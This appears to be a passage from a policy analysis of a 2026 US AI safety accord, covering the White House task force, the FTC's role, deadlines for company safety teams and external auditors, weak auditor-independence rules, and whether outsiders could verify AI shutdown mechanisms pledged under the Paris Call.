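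Unlike in 2023, the administration created a body to follow up. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC head this "Super Intelligence Force". In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

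The FTC chairman's role matters because the commission can act against companies that break their promises, a power Kelley Drye thought could apply to the 2023 commitments. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date would be easier to enforce than most of those commitments. But if the FTC enforced it, the chairman would be penalising companies that the task force is also trying to persuade. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC.

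#### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. The White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Due | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
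| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | The plan itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the company reports that it met |

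Deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which companies could work toward indefinitely without having to finish. Four of the five deadlines are firm. For the last, the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

However, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so an auditor who starts on time may have little to measure against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the standards are "internal", which suggests that each company may set its own.

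#### Who can be an auditor

The accord requires the auditor to be independent but sets no qualifications or conflict-of-interest rules. The company will presumably choose and pay the auditor. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the client didn't write, and they answer to a regulator. The accord requires neither for AI auditors.

People in the audit business noticed this quickly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called it a giant loophole and asked who would audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor wanted rules to protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest, since strict entry rules would benefit established audit firms. But they are right that a company could satisfy the accord with a cheap, superficial audit.

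An audit would also help with promises that go beyond the accord. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call was too weak. To test a shutdown mechanism, an outsider would have to watch the company switch a system off, because using a chatbot or reading a policy can't show whether the mechanism works.
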